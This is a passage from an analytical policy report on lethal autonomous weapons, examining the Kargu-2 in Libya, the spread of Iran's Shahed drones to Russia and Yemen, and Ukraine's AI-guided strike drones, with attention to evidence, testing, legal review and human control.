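One error made the evidence look stronger than it was. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article from the technology site The Verge which reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, those words refer to the Pantsir, a Russian-made air defence system, and the sentence adds that the losses occurred even when the systems worked in a passive mode, which makes sense only for equipment. Pantsir crews may well have died, but the panel did not say so, and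 it attributed the losses to piloted and autonomous weapons together.

Experts quoted in the same article disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst who was among the first to write about the passage, thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the drone could be used autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had been. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer, because a strike by an autonomous weapon in Libya is possible but no death from one has been proven.

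### What STM said before and after

STM's advertising is the best public evidence of what the Kargu-2 could do. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts 2023) compares STM's material from before and after the UN report. In a 2018 video, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and showed it detecting and then hitting a parked pick-up truck. The company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and said the drone's machine-learning software could respond to moving or stationary targets, including people.

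After the press reported on paragraph 63, STM dropped the word "autonomous" from the drone's description. A new brochure said that an operator carried out every strike under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle", and a July 2021 press release said that the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language but not the technology. That seems right, since STM continued to list an automatic target recognition system among the drone's features.

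STM's chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. In Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, he said that the company used its AI mostly for navigation, and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. This would fit a drone whose software suggests possible targets and whose operator picks one. But "pushing the button" could also mean approving the launch, after which the software selects and attacks the target.

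Güleryüz denied both that the Kargu-2 could attack on its own and that it had done so in Libya. STM's 2018 advertising casts doubt on the first denial, though the company may have exaggerated the drone's autonomy when autonomy was fashionable. No public evidence contradicts the second denial. STM may not have known whether the drone attacked on its own in Libya, because the operator chose the mode.

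### Why nobody on the ground could tell

A soldier in a retreating convoy cannot tell by watching a Kargu-2 dive whether a person chose his truck as the target. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* makes the same point and adds that even taking the weapon apart might not show whether it was used autonomously.

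The most useful evidence would be a log from the operator's control station. If it showed that the operator marked a particular truck and the drone hit it 40 seconds later, the strike would have used terminal guidance. If it showed only that someone had entered an area and a type of target, with no further input before the explosion, the strike would be autonomous. An investigator would also need to know which software version the drone was running that day, since a later update could have added or removed the ability to search for targets.

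Testimony from the crew would help to explain the log, especially what the operators could see and what their commander had told them to attack. Testimony alone would be weaker evidence, because operators may not understand how the software chose a target and would have good reason to lie if they had hit the wrong one. Radio recordings are even less useful. A live video signal doesn't prove that a person selected the target, and a lost signal doesn't rule it out, because terminal guidance is designed to keep working without one.

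The manufacturer or the user therefore holds all the good evidence. The explosion would probably destroy any records on the drone, leaving only those in the control station, which an army can wipe. A treaty that banned autonomous strikes without giving inspectors access to logs would be very hard to enforce.

### What came with the drones

Public sources show very little assurance for the Kargu-2 in Libya:

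| Item | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | No trial results; STM's promotional video shows a successful hit |
| Safe operating conditions | None published |
| Operator training | Turkey trained Libyan forces in other skills; no known course on the Kargu-2 |
| Legal review | None published by Turkey or Libya |
| Rules on human control | None published for Libya; STM says that an operator carries out every strike |

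The panel listed seven kinds of Turkish training, including courses in diving, abseiling, infantry tactics and the use of a Turkish howitzer. It identified the first of them in October 2020, four months after the battle for Tripoli ended. It also judged that SADAT, a Turkish private military company, was more likely than not active in Libya, where several sources said it was training fighters. SADAT denied this. Someone must have taught the Kargu-2 crews to launch it, but there is no evidence of whether they also learned the conditions in which its software fails.

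Drones larger than the Kargu-2 need more help from the seller. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that Turkey's TB2s arrived in Libya in 2019 with vehicles for their ground control stations, and that cargo planes brought parts and support equipment for at least three aircraft. The Kargu-2 is light enough for a soldier to carry and needs no runway, so a supplier can deliver a crate of them without sending the specialists who might have passed on some of the rules.

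Unlike Turkey, Libya had a treaty duty to review the weapon's legality, because it had joined Additional Protocol I in 1978. But its government was fighting for its capital and had little chance of getting the test data.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, explained the serious legal questions in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Unlike the Harpy, the Kargu-2 can target people, and fighters in a civil war often wear civilian clothes, so the drone could mistake civilians for fighters. Nasu argued that a commander could largely avoid this problem by using the drone only where civilians were unlikely to be. But that would not protect soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law forbids anyone to attack, and retreating columns are likely to include some. Using a weapon while knowing that it cannot spare such people may amount to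 an order to take no prisoners, which is a war crime.

Nasu thought that the debate about the first death caused by a robot missed the point, because a commander is responsible whether or not a person approves each strike. He has a strong case, but his solution depends on the commander knowing what the software can and cannot recognise, and there is no sign that anyone gave commanders in Libya this information.

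UNIDIR went further, arguing that drones like these would have failed constantly in such surroundings. That is a plausible guess about 2020 software, but nobody has published a record of such failures.

### How the embargo made the evidence worse

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the Security Council's arms embargo "totally ineffective". Earlier, the panel (2019) had found that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates made little effort to disguise what they supplied. The shipments were still hard to inspect. On 10 June 2020, three Turkish frigates blocked a European naval mission that wanted to search the cargo ship *Cirkin*. The ship docked at Misrata the next day, and workers unloaded it in secret while the port was closed to other traffic. Elsewhere, crews stopped unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed overhead.

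Turkey either did not answer the panel's questions about its supply chains or gave few details. The panel also found letters about transferring money from the Tripoli government to SSTEK, a Turkish arms group, including one that requested €169.9 million. The money was almost certainly for military equipment. Any contract might have included training, end-use conditions or limits on the weapons, but neither government has published one.

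The embargo also covered military training. The panel counted each Turkish course as a separate violation because the courses did not fall under the exemption for security assistance. This makes sense if the aim is to keep foreign armies out of a war. But once the weapons have arrived, a supplier that teaches crews to avoid hitting civilians commits a further violation, so it has a reason to hide the training and any record of it. The missing paperwork is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in Libya than it would be in an ordinary sale.

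In 2026 the Security Council allowed technical assistance and training meant to reunify Libya's security forces, according to UNSMIL, the UN mission there. That could allow some training to happen openly, but it does not make the weapons legal.

### The operator's shrinking job

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, as advertised up to April 2023, that at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 appeared to have some automated navigation, so an operator no longer had to fly them by hand. Makers said at least eight, including the Kargu-2 and STM's smaller Alpagu, had software that recognises targets or objects. Most makers also said that a person had to approve the target, and most of the weapons let the operator call off an attack.

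The operator's job had thus moved from flying and aiming the weapon to watching a screen and approving what the software had found. Bode and Watts argue that this can make human control nominal, since an operator may have too little information or time to judge the target. They also suggest that many weapons sold with a human in the loop have a latent ability to attack without one. If so, a company could remove the operator's remaining role just by unlocking a function.

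The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, left the operator no part in choosing the target. Many later designs put a person back in charge by adding a camera and a radio link, and it is in these newer weapons that the operator's role has shrunk. Bode and Watts also had to rely largely on advertising, which their own work on STM shows to be unreliable. They acknowledged the problem and asked states to publish more about how crews are trained and how they control these weapons. They found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons in their catalogue, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3, so the catalogue describes the market before AI targeting became common.

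### Turkish exports and policy up to 2026

STM announced a Kargu export in July 2021, in the same press release that promised complete human control over every mission. There is no reliable public count of Kargu sales, unlike sales of larger armed drones, of which Turkey is now the leading seller. STM is still looking for customers. *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026), an article on the Turkish defence news site Savunma Günlüğü, reported that the company would show its products in Poland, South Africa and Azerbaijan that September, and included a picture of a Kargu swarm.

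Even if STM keeps its promise, an operator who must approve a swarm's 20 attacks in two minutes has an average of six seconds for each. The company has also designed a version of the Alpagu that another drone can launch in flight, which would let an attack begin much farther from the people responsible for it.

In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Turkey promised that "meaningful human control" would guide its development of military AI. It also told the Geneva experts that this control need not be constant or direct, so STM promises more in its advertising than the government does. The government's policy is broad enough that, if a future Kargu searched for its own targets within limits that a commander had set, Ankara could say that this met the policy. STM could then revise its brochure again.

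Turkey's 2025 statement also described its export controls as robust. But the UN experts who monitor Libya found that Turkey, Pakistan and three other states had breached the embargo there between October 2024 and February 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Turkish drones helped to drive Haftar from Tripoli, and he now seems to have some himself. Legalbrief's *Haftar acquires UN embargoed combat drones* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found what appeared to be Chinese and Turkish combat drones at one of his airbases.

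## Iran's attack drones: how the design spread to Russia, Yemen and beyond

Iran exports finished weapons, as Turkey did to Libya, but it has also taught some of its customers to make them. Its best-known export is the Shahed 136, a triangular, propeller-driven one-way attack drone. Russia has launched Iranian- and Russian-built versions at Ukraine since 2022, and Iran launched large numbers at its Gulf neighbours in 2026.

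### From the Harpy to the Geran-2

The Shahed 136 derives from a German anti-radar drone that Israel Aerospace Industries went on to produce as the Harpy. In the mid-2010s the Shahed Aviation Industries Group, which works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, copied the Harpy and added satellite navigation to make the Shahed 131. It then enlarged the 131 and fitted a more powerful engine to make the longer-range Shahed 136. *Uninhabited Middle East*, a chapter in a 2026 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, gives this history, citing a documentary by Iran's state broadcaster.

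The Shahed group had used this method before. In the late 2000s, when it was mainly a helicopter repair business, it copied an Israeli Hermes 200 reconnaissance drone that had crash-landed in Iran. It then enlarged the copy into the Shahed 129, which first flew in 2012 and later carried weapons.

Sanctions have hurt Iran's reusable drones more than its expendable ones. The Shahed 129 needs good sensors and has to fly for hours and return, but Iran has poor access to such sensors and still smuggles in Austrian engines. A one-way drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no camera, and its engine only has to last one flight. Andrea and Mauro Gilli's argument that good drones are hard to build therefore applies much less to one-way drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime was no obstacle either, since Iran is not a member and the Shahed 136 carries only about a tenth of the load that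 triggers the strictest rules.

Iran's copy of the Harpy was less autonomous than the original, giving up the ability to search for radars in exchange for a cheap weapon that could hit stationary targets.

Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022, according to CSIS's September 2026 study *From Shahed to Geran*. That autumn a Russian delegation went to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal that allowed Russia to make the drone, which it calls the Geran-2. A factory in Tatarstan began by assembling Iranian parts. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, started making a version also known as the Garpiya (Harpy). Engineers there replaced the Iranian engine, satellite receiver, flight computer and warhead with Russian or Chinese ones. By 2026 Russia had introduced two jet-powered successors with redesigned airframes.

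Iran also kept supplying new designs. It first displayed the Shahed 107 in June 2025, and by November Russia was using it against Ukraine, according to ArmyInform's *Ukrainian Intelligence reveals the structure of new Iranian Shahed-107 drones* (2025).

### What Russia could make and the Houthis could not

Iran also armed groups in Iraq, Lebanon and Yemen. The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, learned to make only simpler drones, chiefly the Sammad family. The IISS attributes this difference to industrial capacity. The Houthis build the structural parts themselves and buy most of the other components from Chinese commercial suppliers.

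This fits Horowitz's theory that adoption takes money and the ability to reorganise. Russia had the money, an aircraft industry, and two factories that could try different solutions to the same problem. In *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, an article for the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast argues that how fast a country adapts its weapons depends on engineering skill built up over years. But Iran may not have offered the Houthis what it sold to Russia, so comparing the two can't fully separate what each could absorb from what each received.

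The IISS thinks that, of Iran and its allies, the Houthis probably had the most success with drones after October 2023, because they attacked merchant ships that had no defences against them. Iran could build better drones, but its own attacks on Israel mostly failed because Israel and its partners had fighter jets waiting. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 one-way drones, and Israeli sources say none got into Israeli airspace. In June 2025 it launched about 1,000, and Israeli officials say one or two hit Israel, a success rate of 0.2% at best.

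The industrial gap may be narrowing. *Beyond the Axis*, a Century Foundation study of Iran's allies, found that armed groups can now buy Shahed 136 engines directly from China in almost unlimited numbers. It also found that the Houthis, whom Iran had trained, were courting partners in Africa by offering to teach them to use and build drones.

### Flying to coordinates and choosing a target

Most Shaheds and Gerans launched so far have probably flown to preset locations. Russia has since added other kinds of guidance, only some of which involve autonomous targeting.

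| Guidance | Who or what picks the target | Known use | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation to coordinates | A person, before launch | The original design | No |
| Matching the ground to stored map images | A person, before launch | Gerans, by October 2026 | No |
| Live video with a radio link | A person, during the flight | Gerans, widely by early 2026 | No |
| Image recognition on board | A person or the software, depending on the program | A Shahed shot down in June 2025 | Depends on the software |
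| Homing on radar signals | The software, unless a person has assigned a particular radar | Some Geran-2s, by August 2026 | Yes, if it can search for radars |

*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes map matching as a way to keep a drone on course when Ukraine jams its satellite signals. The drone still heads for a place that a person chose, but map matching is easy to mistake for targeting because it uses a camera and image software.

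The June 2025 drone is harder to interpret. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that it contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for AI and video processing. Ukrainian intelligence said the computer could compare camera images with stored models, either to guide the drone onto a target or to select one. Only guiding it onto a target would be terminal guidance. The drone also had a radio modem. Stepanenko, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update*, thought that Russia might have been testing the drone and that an operator could steer it remotely.

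Nobody has published the program from that drone, which would show whether it could select targets.

In 2026 Ukrainian experts found evidence of autonomous targeting in a Russian drone called the Molniya, which is unrelated to the Shahed but carried the same kind of computer. On 6 July one hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could see what kinds of object its software had been trained to recognise. They concluded that the drone had picked its final target itself, probably propane tanks.

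Experts called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The evidence is much better than anything from Libya, though it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw NVIDIA Jetson modules in two other wrecked drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

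It is also unclear whether the strike meets the Geneva definition of autonomy, because Militarnyi writes that the operators designated "an area or target". The software selected the target if they entered an area of the city, but arguably only decided which part of the petrol station to hit if they chose the station itself.

More testing would probably not have saved the three people. If the experts are right, the software recognised what its developers had trained it to recognise, and someone had included petrol stations. Lawyers conducting a proper review would have questioned that choice, since most petrol stations are civilian.

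The case for calling a Geran-2 autonomous is much stronger when it has a radar seeker than when it only flies to coordinates. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported that Russia had begun fitting some Gerans with seekers that detect Ukrainian radars and air defence systems. The seekers restore a role that Iran had removed about a decade earlier, when it turned a radar-hunting weapon into the coordinate-guided drone that Russia copied.

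### What chip controls stopped

Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in March 2022, according to a commentator's newsletter, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). In November 2026, Ukraine's public database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons still listed Nvidia components in seven types of drone and missile.

The best-known chip controls cover AI accelerators, the powerful processors used in data centres, but not the small computers that run a finished model inside a machine (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*). Sanctions on Russia are broader, but they work only if every reseller obeys them. Some chips may reach Russia inside finished electronics, since Militarnyi reports that Russia's V2U drone uses a Chinese mini-computer containing an Nvidia Jetson.

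The number of modules needed is small enough to make smuggling easy. Russia launched more than 38,000 long-range drones and decoys from January to November 2025, according to CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*. Equipping one in ten of them would have taken about 4,000 modules at a few hundred dollars each, or very roughly $2 million in total.

The controls still ended Russia's direct supply and presumably raised what it pays. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts, so a supplier that really cut it off could hurt its drone programme, though that supplier would probably have to be Chinese. Experts cited in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) call the programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components. The researcher Wolf-Christian Paes, quoted by the German broadcaster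 DW, says that China, Russia and Oman have made no real attempt to control the movement of such parts.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and Arab states across the region. By the fourth day, Iran had reportedly launched more than 2,000 drones and about 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first eight days of March. Jalal, in *DATA*, counted at least 7,911 projectiles from Iran and its allies by 7 April, about 68% of them drones.

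The mix of drones and missiles varied by country. Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* found nine drones for every missile in the attacks on Saudi Arabia, but 69 drones and 196 missiles in those on Qatar.

According to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Iran used the drones less to destroy military targets than to disrupt infrastructure and make its neighbours use up expensive interceptors. Even drones that are shot down can use up interceptors, which helps explain why Iran launched so many after its failures against Israel.

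The US military estimated that it had damaged or destroyed as much as 85% of Iran's drone arsenal and the industry behind it, but the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* concluded that the drones could keep doing harm across the Gulf, partly because Iran had dispersed them widely. In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn call the war clear evidence of a new era of drone warfare.

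The war is much weaker evidence about autonomous targeting. The published counts cover launches and interceptions, not how each drone found its target. Oil terminals and airbases don't move, so coordinates are enough to hit them. In RUSI's *Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (2026), Tollast says that Iranian weapons had landed within metres of their targets, a "dramatic improvement" that he links partly to Iran's alliance with Russia. Better navigation could explain that improvement without any software choosing a target.

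The United States used its own imitation of the Shahed, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), for the first time in this war. The Shahed was itself a copy of an Israeli weapon with German origins. China had shown its version, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024. A sanctioned middle power thus supplied the model for all three of the leading military powers, although military technology is usually expected to spread from the strongest states to weaker ones. The Takshashila Institution wrote in April 2026 that countries were adopting, reverse-engineering and exporting the design around the world.

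### Did any assurance travel with the Shahed?

Test evidence is the easiest of the five items to judge, because CSIS describes how Russia changes and tests its drones. Engineers change the drone at the factory without lengthy requalification, try the change in combat, and accept that a meaningful share of the drones they launch will be experimental. Ukraine shot down one Geran on 15 October 2025, a week after its satellite receiver was installed. Combat quickly shows whether a drone gets past air defences, but it does not measure how often the software picks the wrong object, and a week is too short for hundreds of independent trials.

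Jamming is the most important operating limit for a drone that flies to coordinates. In early 2026, a Ukrainian air force official claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks. A drone thrown off course can hit something nobody targeted. Russia responded by making the drones' navigation harder to jam, and it has published no rule against launching them into heavy jamming near towns.

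Iran gave Russian crews some training. The White House said in October 2022 that Iranian personnel were in Crimea helping them use the drones. The help covered launching and operating the drones, and no public evidence suggests that it covered how to avoid hitting civilians.

No legal review of the Shahed or Geran by Iran or Russia has become public. Russia, unlike Iran, has joined Additional Protocol I and so must carry one out. This obligation applies to states, so it doesn't directly bind the Houthis.

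Human control has increased in one respect. Operators had no contact with the first Gerans after launch, but they can now watch live video from some of them and redirect them in flight. Russia developed this itself to make the weapon more effective, and a live camera helps operators hit civilian targets as much as it helps them avoid such targets.

Iran also gave up much of its power to impose the kind of conditions that Turkey builds into its exports. A buyer with its own factory and parts depends little on the seller, so any end-use condition in the $1.75 billion contract would have become harder to enforce as Russia replaced Iranian components.

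The lack of reports about the other items is stronger evidence that Iran did not transfer them if outsiders would probably have heard of a transfer. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Iran gave Russia its trial results, and a 10% chance that such a transfer would have become public by now. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a transfer only from 50% to 47%. If the chance of it becoming public were 80%, hearing nothing would lower the probability to 17%. Trial results and manuals are probably closer to the first case, because documents would not turn up in drone wreckage as circuit boards do. A rule protecting civilians is closer to the second, because a government accused of bombing cities would have a strong reason to publish it.

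## Ukraine: autonomous guidance fielded and tested in war

Russia tests changes to its Geran drones by launching them at Ukraine. Ukraine also learns from combat, but in a more organised way. Its defence ministry has set a pass mark for guidance software, given developers access to a library of battlefield video, and begun buying drones based on their performance at the front. There is far more public evidence about Ukraine's weapons than about Libya's or Pakistan's, but nearly all of it concerns how often the weapons hit their targets.

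### Two answers to jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so an enemy can jam them by broadcasting noise. Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Operators therefore tended to lose control just as the drone neared its target.

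A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most first-person-view (FPV) drone units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50% of the time, mainly because of jamming, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team late that year, wrote that he finished his six months "a bit disillusioned".

Some units replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and leaves no radio signal to jam. Others added terminal guidance, software that could finish the attack if the link failed. An operator using a cable can watch and steer the drone until impact, but loses control of the final approach when terminal guidance takes over.

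Fibre-optic cables now guide 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the state procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92% as many in 2026 by 21 April, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about three times the 2025 pace. Jamming therefore gave Ukraine a strong reason to want terminal guidance, but cables were an alternative.

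Cables have their own problems. The ministry said that fibre prices had risen two- to sixfold, and a drone on a cable cannot chase a truck 150 kilometres behind the front. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) traces the spread of terminal guidance from short-range FPV drones in 2025 to fixed-wing, mid-range drones in 2026. As recently as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research organisation, titled a study *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

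### What the software does and what the operator keeps

According to *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the software can navigate by map matching, as some Gerans do. It can also pick out enemy equipment and personnel in the video, and lock onto a target and home in on it even after the operator has lost contact. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack.

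An operator who marks a vehicle and lets the software fly the final approach still chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack. If jamming cuts the link after the software has locked on, the operator can't call the drone off or see whether someone has just stepped out of a house beside the vehicle. This matters more when the final approach lasts a minute than when it lasts a few seconds.

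The operator's choice of target is also less clearly his own than it used to be. A user quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) was delighted that the software could detect a target a kilometre away and mark it with a little square when he might not see it at all. A person who approves the square has still formally selected the target, but he may be relying entirely on the machine's identification. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the software. His claim is about right for an operator who sees only the square, but it goes too far for one who has a clear picture and half a minute to look at it.

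The Hornet, a one-way attack drone, is harder to classify. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Kyiv Independent puts its cost at about $5,000 and calls its targeting semi-autonomous. But *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a Janes reference work describes a system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". If the Hornet can do all three without an operator, it is an autonomous weapon under the interpretation that the chair of the Geneva talks gave in September 2026, even if Ukrainian operators approve every target.

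ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) cites Russian military bloggers who believe the Hornet uses a Starlink satellite connection as well as AI. Such a connection could let an operator watch from far away. In May the bloggers worried that Ukraine might fully automate the drone within six to 12 months, which suggests they thought a person was still involved in its attacks.

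Ukraine's long-range drones raise the same question. According to the ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the software switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and analyses video to identify military equipment. If a person has chosen only a depot and the software picks a vehicle inside it, the answer is as unclear as for the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

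### The figures for 2026 and who produced them

There is no public count of the guided drones at the front. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and that it wants every front-line drone to have such software. That goal is ambitious because Ukraine was making about 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, compared with about 5,000 drones in 2022.

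Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those connected by cable, so it does not measure how far autonomous targeting has spread.

The best figure for a single guided weapon comes from an unnamed defence source, who told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance. At $5,000 each, 10,000 Hornets cost about $50 million, less than a third of what Canada is paying per SkyGuardian, including support. At that price, Ukraine could afford to use Hornets against individual supply trucks.

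Those trucks were the main targets of the campaign that made the Hornet famous. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that analysts it does not name counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in southern and eastern Ukraine in May 2026. ISW counted at least 35 trucks and other vehicles struck near highways. The two counts are compatible because ISW's ran only to 25 May and included only footage published that month that it could place on a map.

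Neither count gives a hit rate, because neither includes the drones that missed. The 130 strikes also can't be meaningfully divided by a month's worth of Hornets, because the Hornet total covers later months, targets that Janes places inside Russia, and many strikes that nobody filmed.

The accuracy figure most often quoted for AI guidance is 80%. In 2024 the official who spoke to Reuters predicted that FPV drones with AI could hit about that often. In October 2025 an article in the US Army War College's online journal reported that AI had raised accuracy from 30–50% to around 80% (Kirichenko 2025). Those numbers match the official's exactly, so repetition may have turned a forecast into a reported result. Nobody appears to have published a rate measured at the front in 2026. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor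 drones, but that is a maximum, and interceptors attack other aircraft.

If the 80% hit rate is roughly right, the software helps beginners most. Crews would need an average of 1.25 drones per hit, down from two or three for an experienced crew and ten for a beginner who hits 10% of the time. An army that has to replace trained pilots quickly would value that even if its best crews gained little.

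### How a drone gets approved

Ukraine's defence ministry must approve a new type of drone before the armed forces can take it into regular service, and it shortened this procedure for drones in 2023. That September it approved the Saker Scout, which can recognise military vehicles by itself and which Human Rights Watch now lists as an autonomous weapon.

Brave1, a government body set up in 2023 to connect arms makers with the armed forces, runs trials with Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, a ministry account, describes the first large trial of automatic drone guidance to use a single scenario and clear criteria. The pilots took their hands off the controls, and the software had to hit the target. Each of seven makers had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products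 for purchase.

Three attempts can't reveal much. If a system's true hit rate is *p*, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³:

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% |

A system that misses half the time therefore has an even chance of approval. But if all seven systems had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been about 6%, so the typical system was probably more accurate. Still, the trial could not distinguish a system that hits 70% of the time from one that hits 90% of the time, and the pass mark counted only hits. Showing that software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones takes hundreds of trials without an error.

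Most of the later evidence comes from combat at the front. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment, a system that has delivered more than 181,000 drones, robots and other items in 2026. The same combat data is used to rank drones. The General Staff uses this ranking, along with units' requests, to decide which models the procurement agency must buy and how many, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). A drone whose guidance stops working against a new Russian jammer should fall in the ranking without any official having to cancel its approval.

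The ministry also offers developers 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video through its Avengers Labs platform. More than 100 companies use a secure Brave1 data room to train and check software, mainly for shooting down aircraft. The Defense AI Center A1, which the ministry founded in March 2026, collects soldiers' complaints and has units test its solutions directly, according to the ministry's *AI-driven army*. New footage keeps arriving, so developers can keep retraining their models. It isn't publicly known whether a maker must repeat the two-in-three trial after retraining a model.

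The contrast with the American rules is sharp, but it depends on the weapon:

| | Ukraine | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | Ministry admission; for some guidance software, up to three attempts in one scenario | Tests in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts |
| Main evidence | Confirmed results in combat | Trial results, then monitoring in service |
| After a software change | Feedback from units; no published rule on repeating trials | New tests, and a new senior review if conditions have moved well outside what officials approved |
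| Legal review | Article 36 applies; no published review | Required before fielding, but rarely public |
| Senior approval | No published requirement for guidance software | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is semi-autonomous |

Under US policy, most Ukrainian guidance software would count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target. It would need testing but not senior review. A Hornet that searched a road for any military truck would need both.

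### Is combat the best test?

The case for combat as a test is strong because the enemy studies the weapon and changes his jammers from one day to the next, which no test range reproduces. Combat also involves winter, smoke, wrecks that look like working tanks, and frightened operators. A Ukrainian maker whose weapon struggled with jamming, as the American Switchblade did, would find out within weeks, and its customers would use their points to buy other weapons.

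Combat also produces more results than any peacetime budget could buy. Fedorov has advertised this abroad. After meeting Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir, in May 2026, he said partners could train their models "on real data from a modern war", as quoted in The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Units report strikes because strikes earn points, so the data is useful for measuring how often drones hit their crews' intended targets, but it doesn't show what the other drones hit. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 guided drones and confirms 600 hits on vehicles. The record counts the other 400 as misses, whether all of them fell in fields or 380 did and 20 hit civilian cars. In the second case, about 3% of the drones that hit a vehicle hit a civilian one, but the ranking would be the same.

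A confirmed hit can still be a mistake, because video of a burning lorry doesn't show what it was carrying. If the strike killed everyone present, there may be no witnesses. Any witnesses would be on the Russian side of the front, and if they complain to the occupation authorities, Ukraine will hear about it through Russian officials, who have lied about a great deal in this war and whom Kyiv has little reason to believe.

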